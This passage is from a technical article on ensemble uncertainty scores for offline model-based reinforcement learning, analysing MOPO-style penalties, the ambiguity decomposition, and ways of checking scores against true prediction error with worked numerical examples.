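Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance to make probabilities easier to compute. This works well when the members' predictions overlap. But if two members predict means of −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the single Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Its density is highest at 0, where both members' densities are almost zero.

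### What the two terms measure

Researchers usually follow Chua and colleagues in interpreting the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. In a small experiment in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026), the second term behaves as epistemic uncertainty should. An agent can choose between two options, but the dataset records only the first, which gives a reward at random half the time. The ensemble members nearly agree about the first option's average reward, despite the noise. Their disagreement is about ten times larger on the second option, for which they have no data.

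Chua and colleagues applied the same split to whole simulated trajectories. They started 20 simulated copies of a robot from the same state and had each copy follow one randomly chosen member to the end. The average variance among copies that follow the same member estimates the effect of noise. The variance between the members' average trajectories estimates the effect of ignorance about the dynamics. Each copy must stay with its member, because switching members at every step blends the two effects. The split is useful when a robot collects its own data, because a robot that seeks out both kinds of uncertainty may keep returning to situations that are merely noisy, where there is nothing to learn.

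They also compared four kinds of dynamics model in planning. The ensemble of Gaussian networks did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart. A single Gaussian network and an ensemble without predicted variances came close behind, and a single network without a predicted variance did worst. Using an ensemble and predicting a variance therefore both help a planner, but the comparison doesn't test whether each variance term measures the kind of uncertainty it is named after.

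The first term includes misfit as well as noise, because each member's predicted variance contains the squared error of its mean, and averaging does not remove it. Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$ with no noise, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each member's mean can only be a straight line. With plenty of data and training on squared error, every member learns the flat line $\mu = 1/3$. At $x=0$ the true value is 0, so every mean is off by 1/3, and a flexible variance output fitted to the residuals predicts 1/9. Under the usual interpretation, the aleatoric variance there would be 0.11 and the epistemic variance zero, even though the data contain no noise.

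The second term, the variance of the means, depends only on the distances between them, so an error common to all members leaves it unchanged. If the three members in the example had each predicted a mean 5 lower, the variance of their means would still be 0.187. Krogh and Vedelsby noted in 1994 that when every member has the same strong bias, the networks implement very similar functions and agree even on inputs outside the training set.

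An error that all members share therefore adds to the first term if it appears in the training residuals, as it does with the straight lines. Far from the data, it may not add to either term.

### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby derived an exact relation between disagreement and error, known as the *ambiguity decomposition* ("ambiguity" is their word for disagreement). Let $t$ be the true value at an input, and let $D$ be the variance of the members' means there. Each member's error can be split at the ensemble mean:

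$$t-\mu_m = (t-\bar\mu) - (\mu_m-\bar\mu).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

$$\frac1M\sum_m(t-\mu_m)^2 = (t-\bar\mu)^2 - 2(t-\bar\mu)\,\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu) + D.$$

The distances from an average sum to zero, so the middle term disappears. Rearranging leaves

$$(t-\bar\mu)^2 = \frac1M\sum_m(t-\mu_m)^2 - D.$$

The squared error of the ensemble mean equals the average squared error of the members minus their disagreement. In the three-member example, suppose the true value is 2.0. The members are off by 1.0, 0.8 and 0, so their average squared error is $(1+0.64+0)/3 = 0.547$. Subtracting the disagreement of 0.187 leaves 0.36, which matches the squared error of the ensemble mean, $(2.0-1.4)^2 = 0.36$.

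The ensemble mean's squared error is therefore never larger than the average squared error of the members, and it is smaller whenever the members disagree. It can still be larger than the best member's, as it is here, where the third member is exactly right. That member also predicts the largest standard deviation, while the member with the largest error predicts the smallest. The decomposition does not involve the predicted variances, so it cannot rule out such a mismatch.

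The derivation assumes nothing about how the members were produced. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the result for observed outcomes and unequal weights, so $t$ can be a noisy outcome as well as the true mean. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Forward Learning for Regression*, apply the result to predictions from different layers of a single network. They use the disagreement among the layers as an uncertainty score but do not claim it is a calibrated variance.

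However, the gain from averaging depends on using squared error. In the example, the members' average absolute error is $(1.0+0.8+0)/3 = 0.6$, the same as the absolute error of the ensemble mean, so averaging doesn't reduce absolute error here even though the members disagree.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that the decomposition is equivalent to the better-known split of expected squared error into bias and variance. The expectation in that split is usually taken over possible training sets. If it is taken over the $M$ trained members instead, the squared bias becomes the squared error of the ensemble mean, and the variance becomes the disagreement. Averaging the members' predictions therefore removes the disagreement term from their average squared error and leaves the squared error of the ensemble mean.

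### Why disagreement gives a lower bound and no upper bound

A squared error can't be negative, so the decomposition implies that

$$\frac1M\sum_m(t-\mu_m)^2 \ge D.$$

In the example, the members' average squared error is at least 0.187 whatever the true value is. This bound depends only on the three means, so an engineer can compute it at any input, including states that a robot has never visited.

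Krogh and Vedelsby used this to decide which data to collect. They started with a single example of the square wave and added examples one at a time, each time choosing the input with the largest disagreement out of 800 random candidates. The ensemble learned the function better than it did with randomly chosen examples, and the results varied less between runs. Large disagreement at an input guarantees that the members' average error there is also large, which is enough for choosing data this way.

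The bound does not apply to the ensemble mean. The table keeps the three predictions fixed and changes only the true value.

| True value | Average squared error of members | Disagreement | Squared error of ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.547 | 0.187 | 0.36 |
| 5.0 | 13.147 | 0.187 | 12.96 |

The ensemble mean can be exactly right or off by 3.6 with the same disagreement, and the error would be larger if the true value were further away. Disagreement therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the error of the mean. In Krogh and Vedelsby's square-wave experiment, error and disagreement rose and fell together across the inputs, with a correlation they call strong but imperfect. This is a finding about their trained networks, since any other pattern would also be consistent with the algebra.

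An extra assumption can turn disagreement into an estimate of the size of the error. Ni and colleagues treat the ensemble as an approximate *posterior*, a probability distribution over the models that remain plausible given the data. If the truth behaves like one more random draw from the distribution that produced the members, with variance $v$, the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is $v + v/M$. The expected disagreement is $v(M-1)/M$. Their ratio is

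$$\frac{M+1}{M-1},$$

which is 1.5 for five members. Multiplying the disagreement by 1.5 would then give the right squared error on average, although individual errors could still be much larger.

Ordinary training does not ensure that this assumption holds. The members are the networks that a particular design and training method tend to produce, and the real system may lie far from all of them. Gillis and Trappenberg note that ensembles lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods. They point to anchored ensembles, a variant that pulls each member towards its own random draw from a *prior*, the distribution over models assumed before seeing any data. This makes the ensemble approximate a true posterior, but the quality of that posterior still depends on the prior and the type of model. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add that even exact Bayesian averaging does not guarantee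 good behaviour under distribution shift if the model is of the wrong type.

The decomposition also reveals an oddity in the total ensemble variance. Suppose every member predicts the best possible variance, noise plus its own squared misfit. Taking $t$ as the true mean, the average squared misfit of the members equals the squared misfit of the ensemble mean plus $D$. The average predicted variance therefore already contains $D$, and the law of total variance adds it again:

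$$\text{total variance} = \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 + (t-\bar\mu)^2 + 2D.$$

The expected squared outcome error of the ensemble mean is the sum of only the first two terms. With the same three means and true value of 2.0, but with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and each member given its best variance, the total standard deviation is 0.99, while the typical outcome error is 0.78. An ensemble of well-calibrated members therefore overstates the error of its mean wherever the members disagree. This fits a result cited by Gillis and Trappenberg, that ensembles have less of an advantage over other methods once their individual members are calibrated. In practice, members often predict variances that are too small, and the extra $2D$ can make up for part of this.

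## Reducing the ensemble to one number, and what taking the maximum adds

For a robot state of 45 numbers, like that of ANYmal D, an ensemble of seven Gaussian networks outputs 315 means and 315 standard deviations for each state and action. An uncertainty penalty subtracts one number from the reward, so a formula must reduce the 630 outputs to one. Researchers have proposed at least eight such formulas, and two of them can rank the same pair of inputs in opposite orders of uncertainty.

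### The formulas

Let each of the $M$ members output a vector of means $\mu_m$ and a vector of standard deviations $\sigma_m$, with one entry for each predicted quantity. The length of a vector, written $\|\cdot\|$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The *maximum predicted standard deviation* and the *mean predicted standard deviation* use only the second vector:

$$u_{\max} = \max_m \|\sigma_m\|, \qquad u_{\text{mean}} = \frac1M\sum_m \|\sigma_m\|.$$

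The *largest pairwise difference* and the *largest deviation from the average mean* use only the means:

$$u_{\text{pair}} = \max_{m,n}\|\mu_m-\mu_n\|, \qquad u_{\text{dev}} = \max_m\|\mu_m-\bar\mu\|.$$

The pairwise difference comes from MOReL, an offline method that appeared at the same time as MOPO. MOReL ends a rollout when the score passes a threshold, whereas MOPO subtracts a penalty and lets the rollout continue. Yu and colleagues measured disagreement by the deviation from the average mean, and compared it with the maximum predicted standard deviation. The pairwise difference is always between one and two times the deviation, so the two scores can rank two inputs differently only when the inputs score within a factor of two of each other.

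The *total ensemble standard deviation* uses both kinds of output. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization*, give a version that adds up the variances of all the predicted quantities:

$$u_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\frac1M\sum_m\big(\|\sigma_m\|^2+\|\mu_m\|^2\big) - \|\bar\mu\|^2}.$$

Some researchers leave out the square root and use the total variance as the score.

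Two more scores compare the members' whole distributions, which have densities $p_m$. For the *log-likelihood variance*, the software draws a next state $s'$ from one member, computes the log-density that every member gives to $s'$, and takes the variance of those numbers. For the *leave-one-out KL divergence*, it picks one member at random, merges the others into a single Gaussian $p_{-m}$, and measures how far the chosen member is from it:

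$$u_{\text{LL}} = \operatorname{Var}_m\big[\log p_m(s')\big], \qquad u_{\text{LOO}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_m\,\|\,p_{-m}\big).$$

The *KL divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and it is zero only when they are identical.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IPD*, use a more recent score of the same type. For each pair of members, they construct a Gaussian between the two and compute the KL divergence from each member to it, then sum the results over all pairs. They keep a simulated step only if the score is below a cut-off. For two members with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $\delta$ apart, the divergence is $\delta^2/8\sigma^2$. The same gap between means therefore counts 25 times as much when both members predict a standard deviation of 0.1 as when both predict 0.5.

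### Standard deviation or variance

Yu and colleagues write their score as the maximum of $\|\Sigma_m\|_F$ over the members and call it the maximum standard deviation. The *Frobenius norm* $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. But they also write each member's prediction as $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$, and in that notation $\Sigma$ normally holds variances. Read literally, the formula therefore gives a score in the units of a variance, not a standard deviation.

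Later descriptions differ on whether $\Sigma$ holds standard deviations or variances. The formula for the total variance in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* squares $\Sigma$ before adding it to the squared mean, which is correct only if $\Sigma$ holds standard deviations. Zhai and colleagues do the same. The documentation of d3rlpy, an open-source library of offline reinforcement learning methods, gives the penalty as the maximum of $\|\Sigma_m\|$ and describes $\Sigma$ as "the estimated variance". An engineer reusing a published weight λ therefore has to check the code that computes the norm. With a single output and a predicted standard deviation of 0.1, the score is 0.1 if $\Sigma$ holds standard deviations and 0.01 if it holds variances, so the same λ gives penalties that differ by a factor of ten.

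With several outputs, the two readings can also rank inputs differently. Suppose a network predicts two quantities, with standard deviations of 1 and 1 at one input and 1.3 and 0.1 at another.

| Standard deviations | Length of the standard deviations | Length of the variances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1.3 and 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.69 |

The variance version gives more weight to the single most uncertain quantity.

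The score grows with the number of outputs under both readings. If every predicted standard deviation is 0.1, the length is 0.35 for 12 outputs and 0.67 for 45. A weight tuned on a simple robot will therefore penalise a more complex one more heavily. The network in MOPO predicts the reward as well as the next state, which adds one output.

The score also depends on the units. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 radians for a joint's predicted position and 2 radians per second for its predicted speed. The Euclidean norm of the two is 2.001, and doubling the uncertainty about position raises it by less than 0.1%, so the score effectively measures uncertainty about speed. Dividing each quantity by its spread in the training data puts them on a common scale, but it treats errors that are equally large relative to that spread as equally harmful. A small error in a robot's tilt may decide whether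 it falls over, while an error of the same relative size in one joint's speed may hardly matter.

### The reasons given for the score

Yu and colleagues wanted their score to cover both epistemic uncertainty and noise. They chose an ensemble because bootstrapped ensembles estimate a population mean consistently in theory and had worked well in earlier model-based methods. They chose the learned variance because it can recover the true noise if the model is *well-specified*, meaning the network can represent the real process exactly. They took the maximum over members "to be more conservative and robust".

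The formula does not fit this reasoning well, because the bootstrap argument is about the members' means and the score does not include them. The ensemble affects the score only through differences between the members' predicted standard deviations. If the members predict different next states with the same standard deviation, the score is the same as if they had all predicted the same state.

One of the paper's reviews, published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020), criticised the argument about noise. The reviewer pointed out that the performance measure averages over noise, so noise is a lesser concern. The noise should also be about zero in the deterministic simulators used for the paper's tests, although the learned variance probably would not be. The reviewer concluded that the method's gains over its unpenalised counterpart probably came from something other than the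 theory, or else that the benchmarks were a poor test of offline learning.

A likely answer to the reviewer is that in a deterministic simulator the learned variance reflects squared misfit, which is the error the penalty is meant to track. But this differs from the justification Yu and colleagues gave. In these simulators, a well-specified and fully trained network would predict zero variance everywhere, so the penalty would also be zero. The score can be useful there only because the networks are misspecified or not fully trained.

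### Agreement with wide error bars, contradiction with narrow ones

An ensemble of three networks, each predicting the mean and standard deviation of one quantity, can illustrate what each score responds to. At input A, all three means are 0 and all three standard deviations are 0.5. At input B, the means are −1, 0 and 1, and all three standard deviations are 0.1.

| Score | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
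| Maximum predicted standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mean predicted standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0 | 2 |
| Largest deviation from the average mean | 0 | 1 |
| Total ensemble standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0 | 556 or 7,222 |
| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 0 | 1.8 or 5.5 |

The maximum predicted standard deviation is five times higher at A, while every score that uses the means is higher at B. At B, each member predicts a small standard deviation, and the other two members' means are at least ten of those standard deviations from its own, so at most one member can be about right. The maximum doesn't reflect this disagreement, because it would still be 0.1 if all three means were equal.

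A may not be safe, because the 0.5 there could be misfit that all three members share as easily as noise. An engineer who wants a warning at both inputs needs a score that uses both the means and the variances, such as the total ensemble standard deviation. The total ranks B above A with these numbers, but if the standard deviations at A were 1.0, the total would be 1.0 at A and still 0.82 at B, so A would rank first.

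The last two rows have two values at B because both scores depend on a random choice. The log-likelihood variance is 556 if the sampled next state is 0, the middle member's mean, and 13 times larger if it is −1, an outer member's mean, even though the input and the networks are the same. The leave-one-out divergence is 1.8 when the software picks the middle member and 5.5 when it picks an outer one. The log-likelihood variance was designed for a model that predicts images through a compressed internal state, and the leave-one-out divergence for robots that keep collecting data. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that neither transferred well to the ordinary offline setting, and suggests that scores built on the details of each member's Gaussian are too sensitive to how well the network has estimated that Gaussian.

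### A higher level and a different order

Replacing the mean predicted standard deviation with the maximum either raises the score or leaves it unchanged. If the maximum were 1.3 times the mean at every input, dividing λ by 1.3 would restore the original penalties.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a rule that makes such adjustments automatically. The rule starts with λ at 1 and tunes it during training so that the penalty λ$u$ meets a fixed target. A score twice as large therefore ends up with half the weight. In the paper's experiments, λ usually settled within the first 50 rounds of training.

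Adjusting λ cannot make up for a change in the shape of the score, though. Squaring the scores keeps inputs in the same order, but if two inputs score 0.1 and 1, the riskier one's penalty goes from 10 times the safer one's to 100 times. The same paper tested the total ensemble standard deviation and its square, the total variance, as penalties. The variance never led to high performance on Hopper but brought significant gains on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

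Ranking inputs by the maximum of the members' predicted standard deviations, instead of the mean, can change the order only where those predictions differ. Suppose three members predict standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 at input C, and 0.4 each at input D. The mean is higher at D (0.4 versus 0.3), but the maximum is higher at C (0.7 versus 0.4).

| Score | Input C | Input D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.40 |
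| Square root of the average variance | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Maximum predicted standard deviation | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The mean ranks D as riskier than C, but the maximum reverses the order. When all means agree, the total ensemble standard deviation equals the square root of the average variance, which ranks C as slightly riskier. Squaring gives the largest value extra weight, so the total already behaves somewhat like the maximum.

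The orders given by the maximum and the mean can differ only to a limited extent, because the largest of $M$ positive numbers is at most $M$ times their mean. With seven members, an input whose mean score is more than seven times another's must also have the higher maximum. When the mean scores differ by a smaller factor, taking the maximum can reverse the order.

Whether C deserves the higher score depends on why one member predicts 0.7. Away from the training data, each network extrapolates its variance and may or may not predict a high value. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of predicting a high value at an unfamiliar input where the error is large. If the members are independent, the chance that at least one of seven does so is $1-0.7^7$, or 92%. Taking the maximum would then turn an unreliable warning into a fairly reliable one, which may be what Yu and colleagues meant by "conservative".

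The same calculation applies to false alarms. If each member has a 5% chance of predicting a needlessly high value at a familiar input, at least one of seven will do so 30% of the time, and at least one of fifteen 54% of the time. A policy would then receive a penalty at many inputs that the model predicts well. Real members share their design and most or all of their data, so their variances tend to be high or low together. This weakens both effects and brings the maximum closer to a constant multiple of the mean.

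### Growth with ensemble size

The maximum tends to rise as an ensemble gains members, even if the new members are no different from the old ones. For draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected largest value is 1.16 among 5 draws, 1.35 among 7 and 1.74 among 15. The table uses these figures to show how three scores grow with ensemble size. Its values for the maximum predicted standard deviation are calculated for members whose predicted standard deviations at an input scatter around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its values for the two scores based on means are calculated for means that scatter with a standard deviation of 1.

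| Members | Expected maximum predicted standard deviation | Expected largest pairwise difference | Typical standard deviation of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 2.33 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 2.70 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 3.47 | 0.97 |

Going from 5 to 15 members raises the maximum predicted standard deviation by about 11% and the pairwise difference by 49%. The standard deviation of the means, the part of the total that comes from disagreement, rises by 8% and can rise only about another 3% however many members are added. The mean predicted standard deviation does not grow on average. The expected largest draw has no upper limit, but it grows slowly and reaches 2.5 only at about a hundred draws. The growth in the maximum predicted standard deviation also depends on how much the members differ. If they all predict 0.4, the maximum is 0.4 for any number of members. The growth therefore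 varies from input to input, and a new λ cannot fully cancel it.

Measurements on trained ensembles show a similar pattern. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* computes each score with different numbers of ensemble members, using dynamics models trained on datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. One test applied models trained on data from a partly trained policy to data from a random one. The distributions of the maximum predicted standard deviation, the pairwise difference and the leave-one-out divergence all shifted as the ensemble grew. The total ensemble standard deviation and variance were far more stable, which makes their weight easier to tune.

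Adding members also changed the shape of the distributions. The paper measures *skewness*, which is how lopsided a distribution is, and *kurtosis*, which is how much rare extreme values dominate it. Both sometimes increased and sometimes decreased, depending on the robot and the data. No score was completely unaffected, but the total ensemble standard deviation was the most stable in rollouts from policies that had learned to exploit the model. In those rollouts on Hopper, with seven members, the kurtosis was 2.9 for the maximum predicted standard deviation, 9.1 for the total standard deviation, 25 for the total variance and 252 for the log-likelihood variance.

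The figure for the maximum is low partly because high scores bunch together near the top of its range. The soft upper limit on each network's predicted variance may be one cause. When the values bunch together, the penalty is almost the same for a bad input as for a terrible one. The total ensemble standard deviation has no such limit, because the members' means can be any distance apart.

Ensemble size matters when people reuse settings, because a λ tuned with seven members will make the penalty slightly too weak when the maximum covers only five. According to the same paper, MOPO generates its next states with five members but computes the penalty over all seven it trained, while MOReL uses four members for both. d3rlpy defaults to five members and a λ of 1.

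Switching to another score can have a much larger effect. Zhai and colleagues took most of their penalty settings from an earlier tuned version of MOPO but fixed the ensemble at seven members. For one Hopper dataset, they list a λ of 5 for both versions, although the earlier one uses the total ensemble standard deviation and theirs uses the maximum predicted standard deviation. At input A above, where the members agree but have wide error bars, this λ gives a penalty of 2.5 with either score. At input B, where the members make conflicting predictions with narrow error bars, the penalty falls from 4.1 with the total to 0.5 with the maximum.

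### One badly trained member

In statistics, an estimate is *robust* if a few bad values cannot move it far. The maximum is robust to values that are too small, but not at all to values that are too large. For example, if three members of a seven-member ensemble predict a standard deviation of 0.001 when all seven should predict 0.2, the maximum is still 0.2, while the mean falls to 0.11. If only one member is wrong and predicts 5, the maximum rises to 5 and the mean to 0.89. The median stays at 0.2 in both cases.

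Predicted variances can explode as well as collapse. To limit both failures, Qin and colleagues pull the average of the members' predicted variances towards a reasonable target, strongly at the start of training and then gradually less. Because the pull acts on the average, one member could still predict a very high variance if the others predict low ones.

Keeping the best five of seven networks does little to protect MOPO's penalty from inaccurate variances. According to *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the code trains the networks on likelihood but ranks them on mean squared error, which depends only on the means. A network with accurate means and very wrong variances would therefore be kept. The two rejected networks no longer predict next states, but they can still set the penalty because the maximum predicted standard deviation is taken over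 all seven.

The network design also constrains the variance relatively little. Yu and colleagues apply *spectral normalisation*, which limits how sharply a layer's output can change with its input, to every layer except the one that outputs the variance. That layer can therefore turn a small change in its input into a large change in the predicted variance, and taking the maximum passes the largest such change on to the reward.

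### A direct test of maximum against mean

Yu and colleagues compared the maximum and the mean as penalties on a task they call halfcheetah-jump. They took data from a HalfCheetah learning to run, then changed the reward to favour height as well as speed. A good policy therefore has to jump, although the robot in the data was never rewarded for jumping. Over three training runs for each score, the average return was 4,140.6 ± 88 with the maximum and 4,166.3 ± 228.8 with the mean. They concluded that either score is a reasonable choice.

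The difference of 26 is about 0.6% of the return, and the test is too small to show which score is better. If the ± figures are standard deviations across runs, the standard error of the difference is about 140, so a real advantage of 200 or 300 for either score could easily have gone unnoticed. In the paper's main results, MOPO with the maximum averaged 4,016.6 on the same task over six runs. That differs by 124 from the same method's average in this test, almost five times the difference in return between the two scores.

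The returns varied less between runs with the maximum, but this is weak support for the claim of robustness, because two sets of three draws from the same Gaussian will differ in spread by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The result is also for only one task, halfcheetah-jump, with simulated rollouts of only five steps. It is evidence against a large benefit from the maximum on that task, but does not show whether the maximum helps on tasks where the members' variances differ more.

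The same appendix also compares the maximum predicted standard deviation with the largest deviation of any model's mean from the average mean. Both measures did about equally well on standard datasets, but the maximum predicted standard deviation did better on halfcheetah-jump and another task that required new behaviour. Ignoring the means therefore did not hurt performance in these experiments, even though it can miss a contradiction such as the one at input B.

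### Why the maximum is not an upper bound on the error

The largest of the seven members' predicted standard deviations is an upper bound on the other six, but not on the members' errors. If seven calibrated members all predict a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum is 0.5, and about a third of outcomes will still fall more than 0.5 from any given member's predicted mean.

At input B, we can tell from the members' predictions that the score is too low. The outer means are 2 apart, so whatever the true value is, at least one of them is off by 1 or more, which is ten times the score. This matters because MOPO picks a member at random at every step of a rollout and draws the next state from its Gaussian. By the ambiguity decomposition, the average squared error of the three means is at least their variance, 2/3. The root-mean-square error of a randomly picked member's mean is therefore at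 least about 0.82, while the maximum predicted standard deviation is 0.1.

A simple case shows what would make the score a valid bound. Suppose the real system is deterministic, so the true next state is a single point $t$. One of the distances that Yu and colleagues consider in their theory is the *Wasserstein distance*, which in this case is just the average distance between $t$ and the next states drawn from the model. For one member it satisfies

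$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s'-t\| \le \sqrt{\|\mu_m-t\|^2+\|\sigma_m\|^2},$$

because an average distance is never more than the square root of the average squared distance. Now suppose the member has learned the best possible variance for every quantity, which without noise is the squared misfit. The two terms under the root are then equal, and the distance is at most $\sqrt2\,\|\sigma_m\|$. Averaging over randomly picked members gives

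$$\text{distance} \le \sqrt2\,\frac1M\sum_m\|\sigma_m\| = \sqrt2\,u_{\text{mean}}.$$

In this ideal case, the mean predicted standard deviation is a valid bound once λ supplies the factor of 1.41, so the maximum is unnecessary. The maximum could help if some members underestimate their misfit and at least one member predicts a standard deviation large enough to compensate. At B, the maximum is still too small to cover the error, because all three members underestimate the spread by the same amount.

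Yu and colleagues prefer another distance, *total variation*, because it requires weaker assumptions about the reward. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A deterministic system gives the true next state a probability of one, but a Gaussian gives any single point a probability of zero. The total variation between them is therefore 1, however narrow the Gaussian and however accurate its mean. A valid score would have to be at least 1 at every input, making it useless for telling good predictions from bad ones. For deterministic robots, a useful bound requires a distance that depends on how far apart two states are.

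With the Wasserstein distance, the bound still depends on the predicted variance matching the misfit at every input the policy reaches. If all seven networks predict a small variance at a new state where they are badly wrong, the maximum will also be small.

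## Checking the number against true prediction error

No formula for an uncertainty score guarantees that the score rises and falls with the prediction error, so researchers have to check. They compute both the score and the error at many inputs with known answers, then compare them. The same score can pass or fail depending on which error they measure, which inputs they use and how they make the comparison.

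### Choosing the error

With a simulator, a tester can measure misfit. With records from a real robot, only outcome error is available.

For a dynamics model, the tester also has to choose between single-step error and the error that builds up over a rollout. The theory behind MOPO's penalty concerns single-step error. To measure it, the tester takes each state the rollout reached, however unrealistic, and finds out what the real system would do next. Comparing the whole rollout with a recorded trajectory measures accumulated error, and the same uncertainty score can look much worse on that test. The code released for ANYmal D feeds the average prediction back to every member, so all members start each step from the same state and their disagreement does not build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation at a hundred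 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

The result also depends on whether the tester compares the truth with the predicted mean or with a random draw from the predicted Gaussian. Draws from a wide Gaussian tend to land far from its mean, so they add more error where the predicted standard deviation is high. A score based on that standard deviation would then correlate with the error even if every predicted mean were perfect.

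An uncertainty score may track the error in one predicted quantity but not in another. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty estimates for neural networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations, such as those of airflow around a car. All the estimates helped find the parts of the car's surface where the predictions were worst. For the car's total drag, which is what a designer wants to know, the relation between uncertainty and error was too inconsistent to rank the methods.

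*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) describes a robot that had to avoid collisions. Its model's uncertainty was high in open space, but the danger was at the walls. A model can predict a crash accurately and with a small standard deviation, so low uncertainty does not mean low risk. Testing the uncertainty score against prediction error would not reveal this problem.

### Choosing the inputs

The easiest test uses held-out records from the training dataset. It shows how the score behaves on familiar inputs, but a policy trained inside the model will also reach unfamiliar ones. Testing on data collected by other policies covers less familiar inputs. The states that a policy reaches while exploiting the model are the closest to those an uncertainty penalty has to handle.

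Rollouts provide less evidence than their number of steps suggests, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. Singh's 10,000 records from ANYmal D contain only 20 separate trajectories of 400 steps. One set of models had four held-out trajectories. Even if all four agreed, the p-value could not be below 1/8, so no comparison on them could be statistically significant.

An uncertainty score should also be compared with a simple baseline, the step number. Errors tend to grow along a rollout, so the step number alone would rank them fairly well, and a score that did no better would be useless. In Singh's test, disagreement ranked errors better than the step number did.

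### Choosing the measure

Suppose the errors at each input are Gaussian with mean zero, their true standard deviation is 1 or 2 with equal chance, and a score reports that standard deviation exactly. Although this score is a perfect uncertainty estimate, its *linear correlation* (how closely two quantities follow a straight line) with the absolute error is only about 0.39.

To see why, write the absolute error as $\sigma|z|$, where $z$ is a draw from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The average of $|z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, so

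$$\mathrm{Cov}(\sigma,\sigma|z|) = 0.80\,\mathrm{Var}(\sigma) = 0.80\times0.25 = 0.20.$$

The standard deviation of $\sigma$ is 0.5 and that of the absolute error is 1.03. Dividing the covariance, 0.20, by their product gives a correlation of 0.39. It is this low because a single error depends heavily on chance, and even an input with a standard deviation of 2 will often produce a small error.

If the true standard deviation were the same everywhere, an exact score would be constant and so have no correlation with the errors. If the true standard deviation were either 0.1 or 10, the correlation would be 0.68. The correlation therefore depends on how much the inputs differ in difficulty as well as on the quality of the score, and a tester can raise it by mixing very easy inputs with very hard ones.

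The table shows several measures for the exact score, a constant score of 1.42, and a score ten times too small.

| Measure | Exact (1 or 2) | Constant (1.42) | Too small (0.1 or 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear correlation with absolute error | 0.39 | none | 0.39 |
| Rank correlation with absolute error | 0.35 | none | 0.35 |
| Binned error divided by stated standard deviation | 1 and 1 | 1.1 | 10 and 10 |
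| Coverage of one standard deviation | 68% | 68% | 8% |
| Area under the curve, largest tenth of errors | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Average precision, largest tenth of errors | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Neither linear nor rank correlation reflects the scale of the score. A few extreme values can dominate the linear correlation, and squaring the score changes it. Rank correlation avoids both problems, but it counts the order among thousands of tiny errors as much as the order among large ones, so a score can have a high rank correlation and still miss the few very large errors. Lu, Ball and colleagues report both in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but they trust the rank correlation more because nobody knows whether the relation between score and error should be linear.

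For the *binned* comparison, the tester groups inputs with similar scores and compares the root-mean-square error in each group with the standard deviation given by the score. Averaging removes the randomness of individual errors, so an exact score passes this check. However, the check doesn't detect differences in difficulty within a group, and a constant score, which puts all inputs in one group, nearly passes.

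Coverage has a similar weakness. The constant score covers 84% of the errors on the easy inputs and 52% on the hard ones, which averages to the required 68%. Coverage also ignores how far the remaining errors fall outside the interval. Tangsali and colleagues therefore also divide each error by its predicted standard deviation and take the root mean square of the results, which should be 1. A few very large errors raise this value a lot but barely change the coverage.

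The last two rows of the table measure how well the score works as an alarm for large errors. The *area under the curve* is the chance that a randomly chosen input with a large error has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. To compute *average precision*, the tester lowers the alarm threshold step by step and averages the share of alarms that are correct, weighting each step by the number of large errors it adds. Guessing gives the share of large errors in the data, here 0.10. When large errors are rare, the area can be high even though most alarms are false, so average precision is the better guide to how many false alarms a user will get. Both measures treat an error just above the cut-off the same as one a hundred times larger.

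### The 2021 tests on simulated robots

Lu and colleagues trained dynamics models on the D4RL datasets for HalfCheetah and Hopper, which come from policies ranging from random to expert, and ran two tests. In one, the transfer test, they applied each model to data that other policies had collected with the same robot.

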